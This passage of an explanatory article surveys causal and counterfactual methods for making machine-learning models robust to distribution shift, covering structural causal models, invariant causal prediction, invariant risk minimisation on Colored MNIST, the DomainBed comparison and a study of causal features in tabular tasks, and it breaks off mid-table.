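# Causal and counterfactual methods for making learned models robust to change

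## Why learned models fail when conditions change, and what causal knowledge could add

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to past data. It takes inputs, such as the details of a loan application, and returns a prediction, such as the probability of default. Models are usually fitted by ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the training data and chooses the function with the smallest average error. This works well while new cases resemble the old ones. But hospitals change laboratories, banks expand into new states and customers develop new habits. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. A model that was accurate before the shift can be badly wrong after it.

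Causal methods address this problem by using knowledge of how the data are generated. Someone who knows which inputs influence the quantity of interest, and which are only correlated with it, can sometimes predict which of these relationships a change will disrupt. It is much less clear how often this knowledge improves on ordinary training in practice.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a lender that trains a model to predict repayment and finds that applicants in Oxfords tend to repay, while those in sneakers tend to default. If the lender starts granting loans based on shoes, applicants will notice, and soon they will all wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy. The correlation was real in the old data, but it was a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it helped predict repayment even though shoes don't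 affect whether people repay. Something else, perhaps a steady income, influenced both. The lender could not have detected the problem from the model's accuracy on the old data, which was high.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the inputs and y the quantity to predict, called the label. In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but p(y | x), the probability of each label given the inputs, does not. This happens when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to classify cartoons of them. In a *label shift*, the frequency of the labels p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not, as when a disease becomes rarer but produces the same symptoms. In a *concept shift*, p(y | x) itself changes. D2L gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States.

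Covariate shift is a natural assumption when the inputs cause the label, and label shift when the label causes the inputs. Inputs that the label influences, such as symptoms of a disease, are called *anti-causal features*. A model that predicts disease from symptoms can go wrong when the disease becomes rarer, even if the biology is unchanged. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If 10% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has a 47% probability of having it. If only 1% have the disease, that probability falls to 7%. The label shift has also changed p(y | x), so the three kinds of shift overlap, and they are hard to tell apart in real data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) proposes an approximate measure of each kind, because exact measurement would require the true distributions.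 Such measures can suggest which kind of shift lowered a model's accuracy, but they can't establish it.

No method helps if a shift can be anything. If every animal we now call a cat were called a dog tomorrow, the pictures would be unchanged, so nothing in them would reveal the shift. Every remedy therefore assumes that something stays fixed. The standard correction for covariate shift assumes that p(y | x) does, and weights each training example by the ratio of its probability under the new conditions to its probability under the old. This requires unlabelled examples from the new setting, and it fails for inputs that could never have occurred in training. Causal methods make a more selective assumption, and stating it requires a language for the parts of a data-generating process.

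### Structural causal models and interventions

That language is the *structural causal model*. As Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, sets it out, each variable X_i receives its value from an assignment

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i),

where PA_i are the direct causes of X_i (its "parents"), U_i is a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves unexplained, and the noise terms are independent of one another. An arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a graph, which must contain no loops. The joint distribution of all the variables is then a product with one factor, p(X_i | PA_i), for each mechanism.

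Schölkopf illustrates the use of this with weather stations. Altitude and average temperature are correlated in both Austria and Switzerland, though the two countries have different mixes of altitudes. The distribution of temperature given altitude may still be much the same in both, since it reflects the physics by which height cools the air. The data can also be split into the distribution of temperatures and the distribution of altitude given temperature, but neither of these carries over from one country to the other. The correlation alone does not show which split is right. For example, European countries with more storks have reported higher birth rates. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might influence both. In the last case, economic development is a *confounder*, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated. Schölkopf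 points out that nobody can distinguish the three cases from observations of only the two variables without further assumptions.

An *intervention* is an outside change that sets or alters a variable without going through its usual causes. In the model it replaces one assignment and leaves the others alone. The notation do(X = x) marks an intervention that fixes a value. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference between observing and intervening with a farmer's lawn sprinkler. The season influences both the sprinkler and the rain, and the sprinkler and the rain together determine whether the pavement is slippery. Seeing the sprinkler on is evidence of a dry season and so of little rain. Turning it on by hand tells the farmer nothing about the season. In symbols, with d for the sprinkler, r for rain and s for slipperiness,

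p(s | d) = Σ_r p(r | d) · p(s | d, r), but p(s | do(d)) = Σ_r p(r) · p(s | d, r).

Suppose it rains on 30% of all days but on only 10% of the days when the sprinkler runs. When the sprinkler is on, the pavement is slippery with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.5 if it doesn't. The pavement is then slippery on 54% of the days when the sprinkler is on. If the farmer switched it on every day, the figure would rise to 62%, because it would rain on 30% of the sprinkler days instead of 10%.

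The second formula predicts the result of an experiment the farmer has not run, using only passive records. *Identification* means showing that a causal quantity can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions. Here it depends on the graph being right and on the farmer having recorded the rain. If nobody had recorded either the rain or the season, the confounder would be hidden, and the records alone would not determine the sprinkler's effect.

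### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) distinguish seeing, doing and imagining. In their car example, "Will braking hard avoid an accident?" is a question about an intervention (doing), while "Did braking hard prevent the accident?" is a question about a counterfactual (imagining).

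With a structural causal model the answer takes three steps, and lecture slides in the University of Lübeck's *Counterfactuals* work them through for a student named Joe. Encouragement X influences homework H, and both influence the exam score Y:

H = 0.5·X + U_H and Y = 0.7·X + 0.4·H + U_Y.

Joe has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. What would he have scored with twice the homework?

1. Infer the noise from what happened (*abduction*). For Joe, U_H = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and U_Y = 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. These numbers stand for whatever else is particular to him.
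2. Change the equation (*action*). Delete the equation for homework and put H = 2 in its place.
3. Recompute (*prediction*). Y = 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.90.

Setting homework to 2 for the whole class would give a mean score of 0.8 if the noise terms and encouragement average zero. Joe's 1.90 is higher because the first step retains information about him from his actual score. Often the evidence does not determine the noise exactly. The first step then gives a probability distribution over the noise, as in the general form of the procedure in a Linköping University lecture.

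Answering counterfactual questions requires more knowledge than predicting the effects of interventions. Suppose half of patients recover after taking a pill, and half of untreated patients also recover. The pill may do nothing, or half of all patients may recover only with it and the other half only without it. A randomised trial gives the same result in both cases. But a patient who took the pill and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and stayed ill in the second. Telling these cases apart requires knowledge of the functions and the noise that the trial can't provide.

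### The case for predicting from causes

An *environment*, or domain, is one set of conditions under which people collect data, such as a hospital, a state or a year. The central claim is that, under certain conditions, the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every environment, including those nobody has seen yet. This property is called *invariance*. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) requires that the environment neither act directly on Y nor change the mechanism between the inputs and Y, though it may change the inputs in any way. The data must also include all of Y's direct causes, with no hidden confounder. The proof is trivial, as Bühlmann says, because the distribution of Y given its causes depends only on Y's equation and noise, which are the same in every environment.

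If the relation between Y and its causes is invariant, predicting Y from its causes minimizes the worst-case error across environments. Suppose Y is a function of its causes plus noise of variance σ². A predictor that uses this function has mean squared error σ² in every environment. In an environment where all inputs other than the causes have been replaced with random numbers, no predictor can do better, because the data contain no information about the noise. Every predictor therefore has a worst-case error of at least σ², and the causal predictor achieves this minimum. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version, in which any set of inputs with an invariant relation to Y can replace the direct causes, and the worst case is taken over all distributions that share that relation.

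*Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) reports a result by Meinshausen that, for linear models, the causal predictor is the only one whose worst-case error stays bounded when interventions of any strength can affect every variable except Y. Any other predictor has a wrong coefficient on at least one input, and its error grows without limit as interventions push that input to more extreme values.

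### A worked example

An example with three variables shows both the protection and its drawback. Let X1 be standard normal, let Y = X1 + noise, and let X2 = c·Y + noise, where the two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. X1 is a cause of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y. The coefficient c determines how X2 depends on Y, and only c differs between environments. In training, c = 1.

Ordinary regression on both inputs finds the predictor 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2. Given X1, Y has variance 1, and X2 measures Y with an error of the same variance, so the best guess is halfway between X1 and X2. Its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for the causal predictor, which is X1 alone.

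At a new value of c, the error of the regression predictor on a single case is

Y − 0.5·X1 − 0.5·X2 = 0.5(1 − c)·X1 + (1 − 0.5c)·(noise in Y) − 0.5·(noise in X2).

The three terms are independent and each variable in them has variance 1, so the mean squared error is

0.25(1 − c)² + (1 − 0.5c)² + 0.25.

| c in the new environment | Error of 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | Error of X1 alone | Lowest possible error at this c |
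|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

As c falls from 1, the causal predictor has the lower error only when c is below about 0.38, so the link between Y and X2 can lose more than half its strength before ignoring X2 is better. Below that point, the original regression's error grows quickly. Its error is also higher than the causal predictor's if c rises above about 2.62. The last column, 1/(1 + c²), is the error of a regression refitted in the new environment. At c = −1, X2 is as informative as it was in training but with the sign reversed, and the causal predictor makes no use of it.

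The better predictor depends on how c is expected to vary. If c could be 0, the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error, because X2 is pure noise when c is 0 and no predictor can then have an error below 1. If c is certain to stay between 0.5 and 1.5, the regression has the lower worst-case error, at most 0.875. If c varies around its training value of 1 with standard deviation s, the regression's average error is 0.5 + 0.5s², which is below the causal predictor's error of 1 whenever s is below 1, even if c is sometimes 0.

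Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a model of the same form, in which training also covers several environments. When the coefficient corresponding to c varies around zero, a predictor trained on the pooled data never does better on average than the invariant predictor. When the coefficient varies around a nonzero value, their guarantee that the invariant predictor does better holds only if the variation is large enough.

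### Where the conditions fail

In most applications, at least one cause of the outcome is unrecorded. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) illustrates the effect with a model in which Y = C1 + C2 + noise, C1 is unrecorded, and another input, X = C1 − C2 + noise, carries some information about it. C1, C2 and both noise terms have variance 1. The rule "use only causes" discards X because X does not influence Y. Predicting from C2 alone gives a mean squared error of 2, and adding X reduces it to 1.5. If the mean of C1 then rises by 2 and neither predictor is refitted, the error rises to 6 with C2 alone, because the shift changes Y but not C2, and to 2.5 with both inputs. If X instead gains extra noise with standard deviation 2, the error stays at 2 with C2 alone and rises to 2.5 with both inputs.

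Hidden causes seem to me the most serious weakness in the case for causal predictors. If a cause of Y is hidden, the distribution of Y given the *observed* causes changes whenever the hidden one does, so the relationship is no longer invariant. To address this, Zuo and Wang choose the inputs separately for each environment, using features of its unlabelled data such as variances and correlations. Their method requires training environments in which the stand-in for the hidden cause sometimes fails, and it cannot work when two shifts look identical in the inputs but require different choices of inputs. The gains were small in one of their two applications, predicting income from census data.

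Causal models may also be too conservative when interventions have bounded strength, as Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) note in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* and as the range from 0.5 to 1.5 showed above. They also prove that when interventions push inputs outside the training range, a guarantee needs strong assumptions about the shape of the function, such as that it continues in a straight line. For example, a doctor who knows that a drug's dose influences blood pressure can't predict from that alone what happens at ten times the highest recorded dose.

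The rule "use only causes" can be stricter than robustness requires. If we add to the worked example an input X3 = Y + noise whose equation never changes, a predictor that uses X1 and X3 has an error of 0.5 in every environment, even though X3 is an effect of Y. Robustness depends on whether the relation is stable, and causes are only one source of stable relations. However, choosing the stable set with the lowest training error does not always give the best one. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) contains an example in which a selection rule of this kind returns a predictor with a worst-case error of 3/4 when 2/3 was available.

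All of this rests on an assumption that no amount of training data can check. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues can test whether a relation is invariant across the environments they have, but they acknowledge that they are assuming it will also hold in the next one.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that one mechanism can stay the same while others change comes from economics. In the 1940s the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo formulated the assumption that changing one equation in a system leaves the others intact, and Bühlmann traces the invariance of causal prediction back to him. Judea Pearl, who developed the modern theory of causal graphs, called his account of counterfactuals "structural" in honour of the equations of Haavelmo and other econometricians. Schölkopf, Peters and their colleagues brought the idea into machine learning as the principle of independent mechanisms, which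 says that the process generating the data consists of modules that don't influence one another, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. Schölkopf adds the hypothesis that small changes in the world usually affect only a few of these modules at once, and much of the practical promise of causal methods depends on whether this hypothesis holds.

Haavelmo reasoned from causes to invariance. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen reasoned in the opposite direction. Their procedure tests every subset of inputs for invariance across the available environments and keeps only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. If the conditions hold and the tests are run at the 5% level, then with probability at least 95% every input it keeps is a direct cause. The method is cautious, and in data on 6,170 yeast genes, with 160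 ordinary measurements and 1,479 from strains in which experimenters had deleted a gene, it found only eight effects. The deletion experiments confirmed six of them as strong. When all the environments are alike, the method keeps no inputs, which is sensible for discovering causes but of little use for prediction.

Later methods apply the same idea in different ways, and each of the next nine sections covers one case. The first is invariant risk minimisation, which trains a neural network to find stable relations in raw images. A later case uses graph rules to determine which results carry over from one population of patients to another.

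## Coloured digits: learning what stays the same across environments

Invariant causal prediction, a procedure by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, finds causes by testing subsets of inputs. It suits tables with a modest number of named columns, but an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and no single pixel causes the label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) also compares environments, but it lets a neural network construct its own features. Its best-known test uses handwritten digits coloured red or green, on which ordinary training fails badly. On other image tasks, researchers have found little benefit from IRM.

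### Testing every subset of inputs

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* describes a fast version of the subset test. For each subset of inputs, the analyst fits one regression to the pooled data and computes the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values. The subset passes if the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment. The procedure keeps only the inputs common to all passing subsets. Its 95% guarantee holds because the set of true causes passes with at least that probability, and when it passes, every input kept is a true cause.

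The three-variable example from the previous section shows the test at work. X1 influences Y, and Y influences X2 with strength c. Suppose there are two environments, with c = 1 and c = 0.5. With unlimited data, separate regressions in the two environments would give these results:

| Inputs used | Best prediction and residual variance at c = 1 | The same at c = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, variance 2 | 0, variance 2 | passes |
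| X1 | X1, variance 1 | X1, variance 1 | passes |
| X2 | 0.67·X2, variance 0.67 | 0.67·X2, variance 1.33 | fails |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, variance 0.5 | 0.8·X1 + 0.4·X2, variance 0.8 | fails |

The empty set passes because Y has the same distribution in both environments. It shares no inputs with {X1}, so the procedure returns no causes. If X1 also had a variance of 4 in the second environment, the variance of Y would rise from 2 to 5 and the empty set would fail. Only {X1} would then pass, and the procedure would correctly return X1.

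There are 2^p subsets of p inputs, so a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 784 inputs, has about 10^236. A faster search would not help, because no subset of pixels contains an object's shape and leaves out its colour. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out that causal relations hold between the things in front of the camera, which the pixels only record.

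They also object to requiring residuals to have the same distribution in every environment. In one of their examples, X1 predicts Y with a coefficient of 1 in both environments, but the noise in Y has variance 10 in one and 20 in the other. The subset test rejects {X1}, even though the best prediction from X1 is the same in both.

### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues motivate their method with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another show green pasture. A model trained on the pooled pictures learns to associate green with cows, and it fails on a cow on a beach. Keeping the two sets apart reveals that the link between cows and green varies while the link between cows and their shape does not. Shuffling the data before training, which is normal practice, destroys this information.

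IRM divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let R^e be the average error, or risk, in environment e. The full objective is

minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimises R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

The sum is the objective of ordinary training. The constraint requires that, given the features, one classifier be the best possible in every environment. For squared error and the usual classification loss, this means the average value of Y for a given set of features is the same in every environment where those features occur. Greenness violates the constraint because the best classifier based on it would be more confident in the country where 90% of cows stand on grass.

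The constraint is hard to enforce, since checking it for a single Φ means solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment. The practical version, called IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} R^e(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ.

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and w is a dummy classifier, a single number fixed at 1 that multiplies the prediction. The gradient measures whether the error in environment e would fall if all predictions were scaled up or down slightly. If it is zero in every environment, slight rescaling would not reduce the error in any of them. The weight λ sets how much the gradient counts relative to accuracy.

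For squared error, the gradient is 2·E[Φ(Φ − Y)]. In the three-variable example, the ordinary regression fitted at c = 1 predicts 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2. Its gradient is 0 at c = 1, where the regression is optimal, and −0.25 at c = 0.5, where its error would fall if its predictions were about 14% larger. Its penalty is therefore 0.0625λ. The causal predictor, X1 alone, has a gradient of 0 at every c, so its penalty is 0.

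Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRM on simulated linear data with ten causes of the target, ten effects and three training environments. They used eight variants, some with a hidden confounder and some in which the observed inputs were mixtures of the underlying causes and effects. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ordinary training or invariant causal prediction in all eight. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject true causes, as expected of a conservative method.

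### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. To make Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem with a misleading clue:

1. Give each image a provisional label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 25%. The result is the label to predict, so a model that reads every digit perfectly is right 75% of the time.
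3. Copy the final label into a colour code, then flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment. The probability is 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Colour therefore agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of the images in the two training environments, but in only 10% of the test images. The causal structure is that of the three-variable example, since the digit influences the label and the label influences the colour. The results are averages over ten runs:

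| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

A rule based only on colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test, and the ordinarily trained network came close to both figures. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than that network's in training and about 50 points higher in the test. Unlike the greyscale model, IRM doesn't need a person to identify colour as the feature to remove. But it did not remove the influence of colour completely. The relationship between its predictions and the labels still varied across environments, especially for its most confident predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute this larger variation to the small number of images with such predictions.

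The task is extreme because the correlation between colour and label reverses in the test. In a new environment where colour agreed with the label more than 75% of the time, the colour rule would be more accurate than any rule based on shape. Colored MNIST shows that the penalty can find a stable relation when one exists and the unstable one reverses in the test. It doesn't show how often real image collections meet these conditions.

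### How many environments are needed

In the three-variable example, an unstable relation can look stable in training. Regressing Y on X2 alone gives a slope of 2/3 both at c = 1 and at c = 0.5. The predictor (2/3)·X2 therefore satisfies IRM's constraint in both environments, although X2 is an effect of Y and its relation to Y changes with c. Its errors of 0.67 and 1.33 add up to 2, as do the two errors of 1 for the causal predictor, X1, so the objective is equal for both. At c = −1, however, the error would be 6 for (2/3)·X2 and 1 for X1. A third training environment with c = 0 would rule out (2/3)·X2, because X2 would be pure noise there.

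For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are varied enough and there are more than d − r + d/r of them, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent dimensions in the representation. With 100 inputs, the formula gives 199 for a one-dimensional representation and 100 for a ten-dimensional one. They consider this requirement pessimistic because two environments were enough for Colored MNIST. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

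Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold for classification. In their model, each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two groups of features that depend on it. The invariant features are normally distributed around y·μ_c, with the same μ_c in every environment. The environmental features are normally distributed around y·μ_e with variance σ_e², and both μ_e and σ_e² change between environments. The classifier receives only a mixture of the two groups. They assume unlimited data from each of E environments to separate the effects of the objective from those of small samples.

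If the observations are a linear mixture of invariant and environmental features, and the number of training environments E exceeds the number of environmental features d_e, the solution to the IRM objective is the best predictor based only on invariant features. If E is d_e or less, the solution relies on environmental features. In that case, some predictor that uses only environmental features has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor, so it scores better on the objective.

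A combination of environmental features with weights p supports the same classifier in every environment if the ratio p·μ_e / σ_e² is the same in all of them. Each environment adds one linear equation, and there are d_e weights to choose. When there are at least as many weights as equations, a solution generally exists, so the constraint can't exclude it. The exact threshold depends on the model, and in the regression example above two environments were too few to exclude even one unstable input. Images can have many environmental features (background, lighting, camera, season), and few datasets come from that many distinct environments.

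The result for nonlinear mixtures is more discouraging. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can nearly minimise the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training data, yet match the predictor from ordinary training on nearly all inputs from any environment sufficiently different from those in training. If the environmental correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. Such a predictor can exist when the training environments barely overlap, because a flexible model can behave well near the data it has seen and do anything elsewhere. A low value of the objective therefore does not guarantee robustness. However, the theorem does not show that training a network would find this predictor, and the Colored MNIST result shows that training sometimes finds a better one.

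### When the practical penalty accepts the wrong predictor

More environments do not always help. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour. Each bit agrees with the label with some probability. With the original probabilities, the practical penalty leads to the right predictor, which uses only the digit. The paper then changes the probabilities so that the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time, while the colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other.

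With labels coded as +1 and −1, the full IRM objective leads to a prediction of 0.8 or −0.8 that depends only on the digit. The practical version leads to a prediction of about ±0.96 when digit and colour point to the same label and ±0.29 when they disagree. When the colour then agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the losses (half the mean squared error) are:

| Predictor | Loss in the test environment |
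|---|---|
| Full IRM | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| Practical IRM | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 |

The practical version does worse than ordinary training on a problem nearly identical to the one that motivated it. Its confidence is worse but its accuracy is the same, because in this case all three trained predictors choose the label that the digit indicates and so are right equally often.

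The penalty misses the problem because it depends on only one number per environment, the gradient with respect to the scale of the predictions. In the first training environment, when the predictor's output is 0.96, the average label is 0.95, so the output is slightly too high. When its output is 0.29, the average label is 0.38, so the output is too low. Scaling all predictions up would reduce the second error and increase the first. These effects cancel exactly, so the gradient is zero even though the predictor is wrong in both groups. In this example, the gradient is also a linear function of how often the colour agrees with the label. If it is zero in two environments that differ only in how often they agree, it is zero in every such environment, including the test environment, so adding more of them to the training data would not reveal the mistake.

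Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that a linear classifier could let some non-invariant predictors through, but left open whether the error term would always exclude them. The two-bit example shows that it doesn't. A richer penalty that compared predictions with average labels group by group would catch this case, but it would need enough data in each group.

Even if the digit's relation to the label is exactly the same in two environments, the relations estimated from finite samples will differ slightly by chance, so a strict constraint would reject the right predictor along with the wrong ones. Kamath and colleagues call IRM "extremely fragile to sampling" for this reason. They also show that even a truly invariant predictor can have different losses in different environments. Because IRM chooses among invariant predictors by their training loss, it can choose one that does worse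 in other environments.

### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper with two others, ran the largest early test of these methods. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), introduced a common testing framework called DomainBed and used it to compare ordinary training with eight methods designed for new environments, including IRM. They used seven image datasets, among them Colored MNIST and collections that mix photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches. In each test they held out one environment and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

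They paid particular attention to how a researcher chooses settings such as IRM's λ. Normally one keeps back some validation data and picks the settings that score best on it. When the test environment differs from the training ones, it isn't obvious where the validation data should come from, and the choice turned out to decide the result on Colored MNIST:

| Source of the validation data | Colored MNIST, ordinary training (%) | Colored MNIST, IRM (%) | All seven datasets, ordinary training (%) | All seven datasets, IRM (%) |
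|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training environment in turn, held out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| The test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

The Colored MNIST figures average over all three choices of test environment, so they are not comparable with the 17.1% and 66.9% reported earlier. IRM has a large advantage only when the researcher can use labelled data from the test environment to choose settings. On validation images from the training environments, using colour improves accuracy, so choosing settings by that accuracy favours those that leave the penalty ineffective. A user who had labelled data from the new environment could train on it, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard choosing settings with such data as a valid benchmark.

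No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, it averaged about 1.8 points below ordinary training, mostly because it scored 36.0% on DomainNet, compared with 41.6%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ordinary training did well because they used a larger network (ResNet-50, with 50 layers), tuned it carefully and applied strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). They describe augmentation as a way of removing features. For example, a network trained on pictures with randomly shifted colours learns not to rely on colour, without any causal method. This works when someone can guess which features are misleading, as with the greyscale digits.

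Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, changing the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they are labelled. Arjovsky and colleagues had argued, in the dialogue that closes their paper, that ordinary training should do well when people label images by looking at them, because the image then causes the label and the relation between the two is stable. They expected invariance to help more when the label has another origin, as when a model has to predict the result of a biopsy from an X-ray. The DomainBed result is therefore good evidence against using IRM by default on ordinary image collections, but weaker evidence about data in which a strong correlation reverses. The next section returns to the criticism that benchmarks contain too few harmful shifts, with tests on tabular data.

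These scores and the updates that followed are now out of date. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reprints later figures from the official DomainBed code, with averages of 70.9% for ordinary training and 70.6% for IRM without DomainNet. The best method there, which aligns the averages and correlations of features across environments, reached 71.8%. *ERM++* (2023) reports that ordinary training with further tuning outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed, and that the same tuning improved results by 15% on ViT-B, a newer type of image network. The ranking of methods has depended on how much effort went into the baseline, and it could differ for much larger pretrained models.

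### Can varied data replace the penalty?

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, offer another explanation for the strength of ordinary training. They argue that large differences among the training environments lead it towards an invariant predictor without any penalty. In their main experiment they trained on two versions of Colored MNIST and tested both where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time:

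| Colour agreement in the two training environments | Ordinary training, test accuracy (%) | IRM, test accuracy (%) | Greyscale model, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% (the original task) | 28.3 | 15.2 | 64.5 |
| 90% and 50% | 49.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |

Ordinary training improved by 21 points, to 49.5%, when the environments differed more, but this was still no better than guessing, and IRM did better with the same data. The ordinarily trained network also depended less on colour. When Zheng and Teng swapped red and green in images from the 90% environment, its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 28.9% in the original task, and from 76.3% to 43.6% after training on the more varied pair.

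IRM's 15.2% on the original task is far below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported. The colour probabilities in each environment are the same in both papers, so the difference must come from how the networks were trained and tuned. The greyscale model also scored lower here, at 64.5% instead of 73.0%, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap. Together with the DomainBed figures, this suggests that IRM's original success depends heavily on the choice of settings.

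Zheng and Teng's theoretical argument is less convincing than their experiment. Their main theorem bounds the share of environments in which a learned predictor is far from the true labelling rule, and the bound tightens as a quantity α grows. But α is only an upper limit on how much the environments differ. The same data also satisfy the theorem's assumption with a larger α, up to a maximum set by the number of environments. The bound can therefore tighten without any change in the data, so it can't show that real differences between environments help.

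The gain must come from colour having become a weaker clue, not from the larger difference between the environments. Replacing the 80% environment with a 50% one increases that difference, but it also lowers the average agreement between colour and label from 85% to 70%. Ordinary training ignores which environment an image comes from, so only the average can affect it. For example, it would learn the same thing from an equal mixture of images with 100% and 70% agreement as from two environments with 85% each, because the distribution is the same.

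The same is true of their simulated regression, in which Y influences X2 with varying amounts of noise. With noise variances of 1, 2 and 3 in three environments, a pooled regression gives X2 a weight of 0.33. With variances from 1 to 30 in thirty environments, the weight falls to 0.06. A single environment with a noise variance of 15.5, the average of the thirty, would give the same weight without any shift.

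Collecting data from environments where the misleading clue fails makes ordinary training rely on that clue less, but this may not be enough. In the pooled data, colour matches the label 70% of the time on average and the digit matches it 75% of the time, so the most accurate rule would follow the digit and score 75% in the test. The network scored 49.5%, so it was still using colour, probably because colour is much easier to learn than shape.

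## Sixteen tabular tasks: do causal features predict better in new places?

When invariant risk minimisation does no better than ordinary training on images, causal features may not help, or the network may never have found them. It is easier to tell which with tables of personal records, because every column has a name and a researcher can pick out the causes by hand. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks. In every task, all the available columns together predicted at least as well in a new environment as the causes alone. Other researchers have since proposed three explanations, without disputing the measurements.

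### Sorting the inputs

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each one, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person has diabetes, is unemployed or voted in a presidential election. Fourteen tasks come from the TableShift benchmark and two from American surveys of medical spending and household income.

Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a doctor, and then sorted the inputs by these rules:

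- A *causal* input almost certainly influences the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences it.
- An *arguably causal* input is either causal, or influences the outcome but may also be influenced by it, or plausibly but not certainly influences the outcome. This set therefore contains all the causal inputs.
- An *anti-causal* input is almost certainly an effect of the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue.

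The diabetes task has 25 inputs. Four count as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal group has 17 inputs, made up of those four and others such as obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make patients gain weight, so the influence may run both ways. Six inputs are anti-causal, including high blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease, which diabetes makes more likely. Health insurance is also in this group, because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to buy it. The remaining two inputs fit none of the groups.

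The table shows half of the tasks. A dash means that Nastl and Hardt identified no anti-causal inputs.

| Task | What separates the environments | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | Body-mass index | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Hospital mortality | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Income | Region of the US | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
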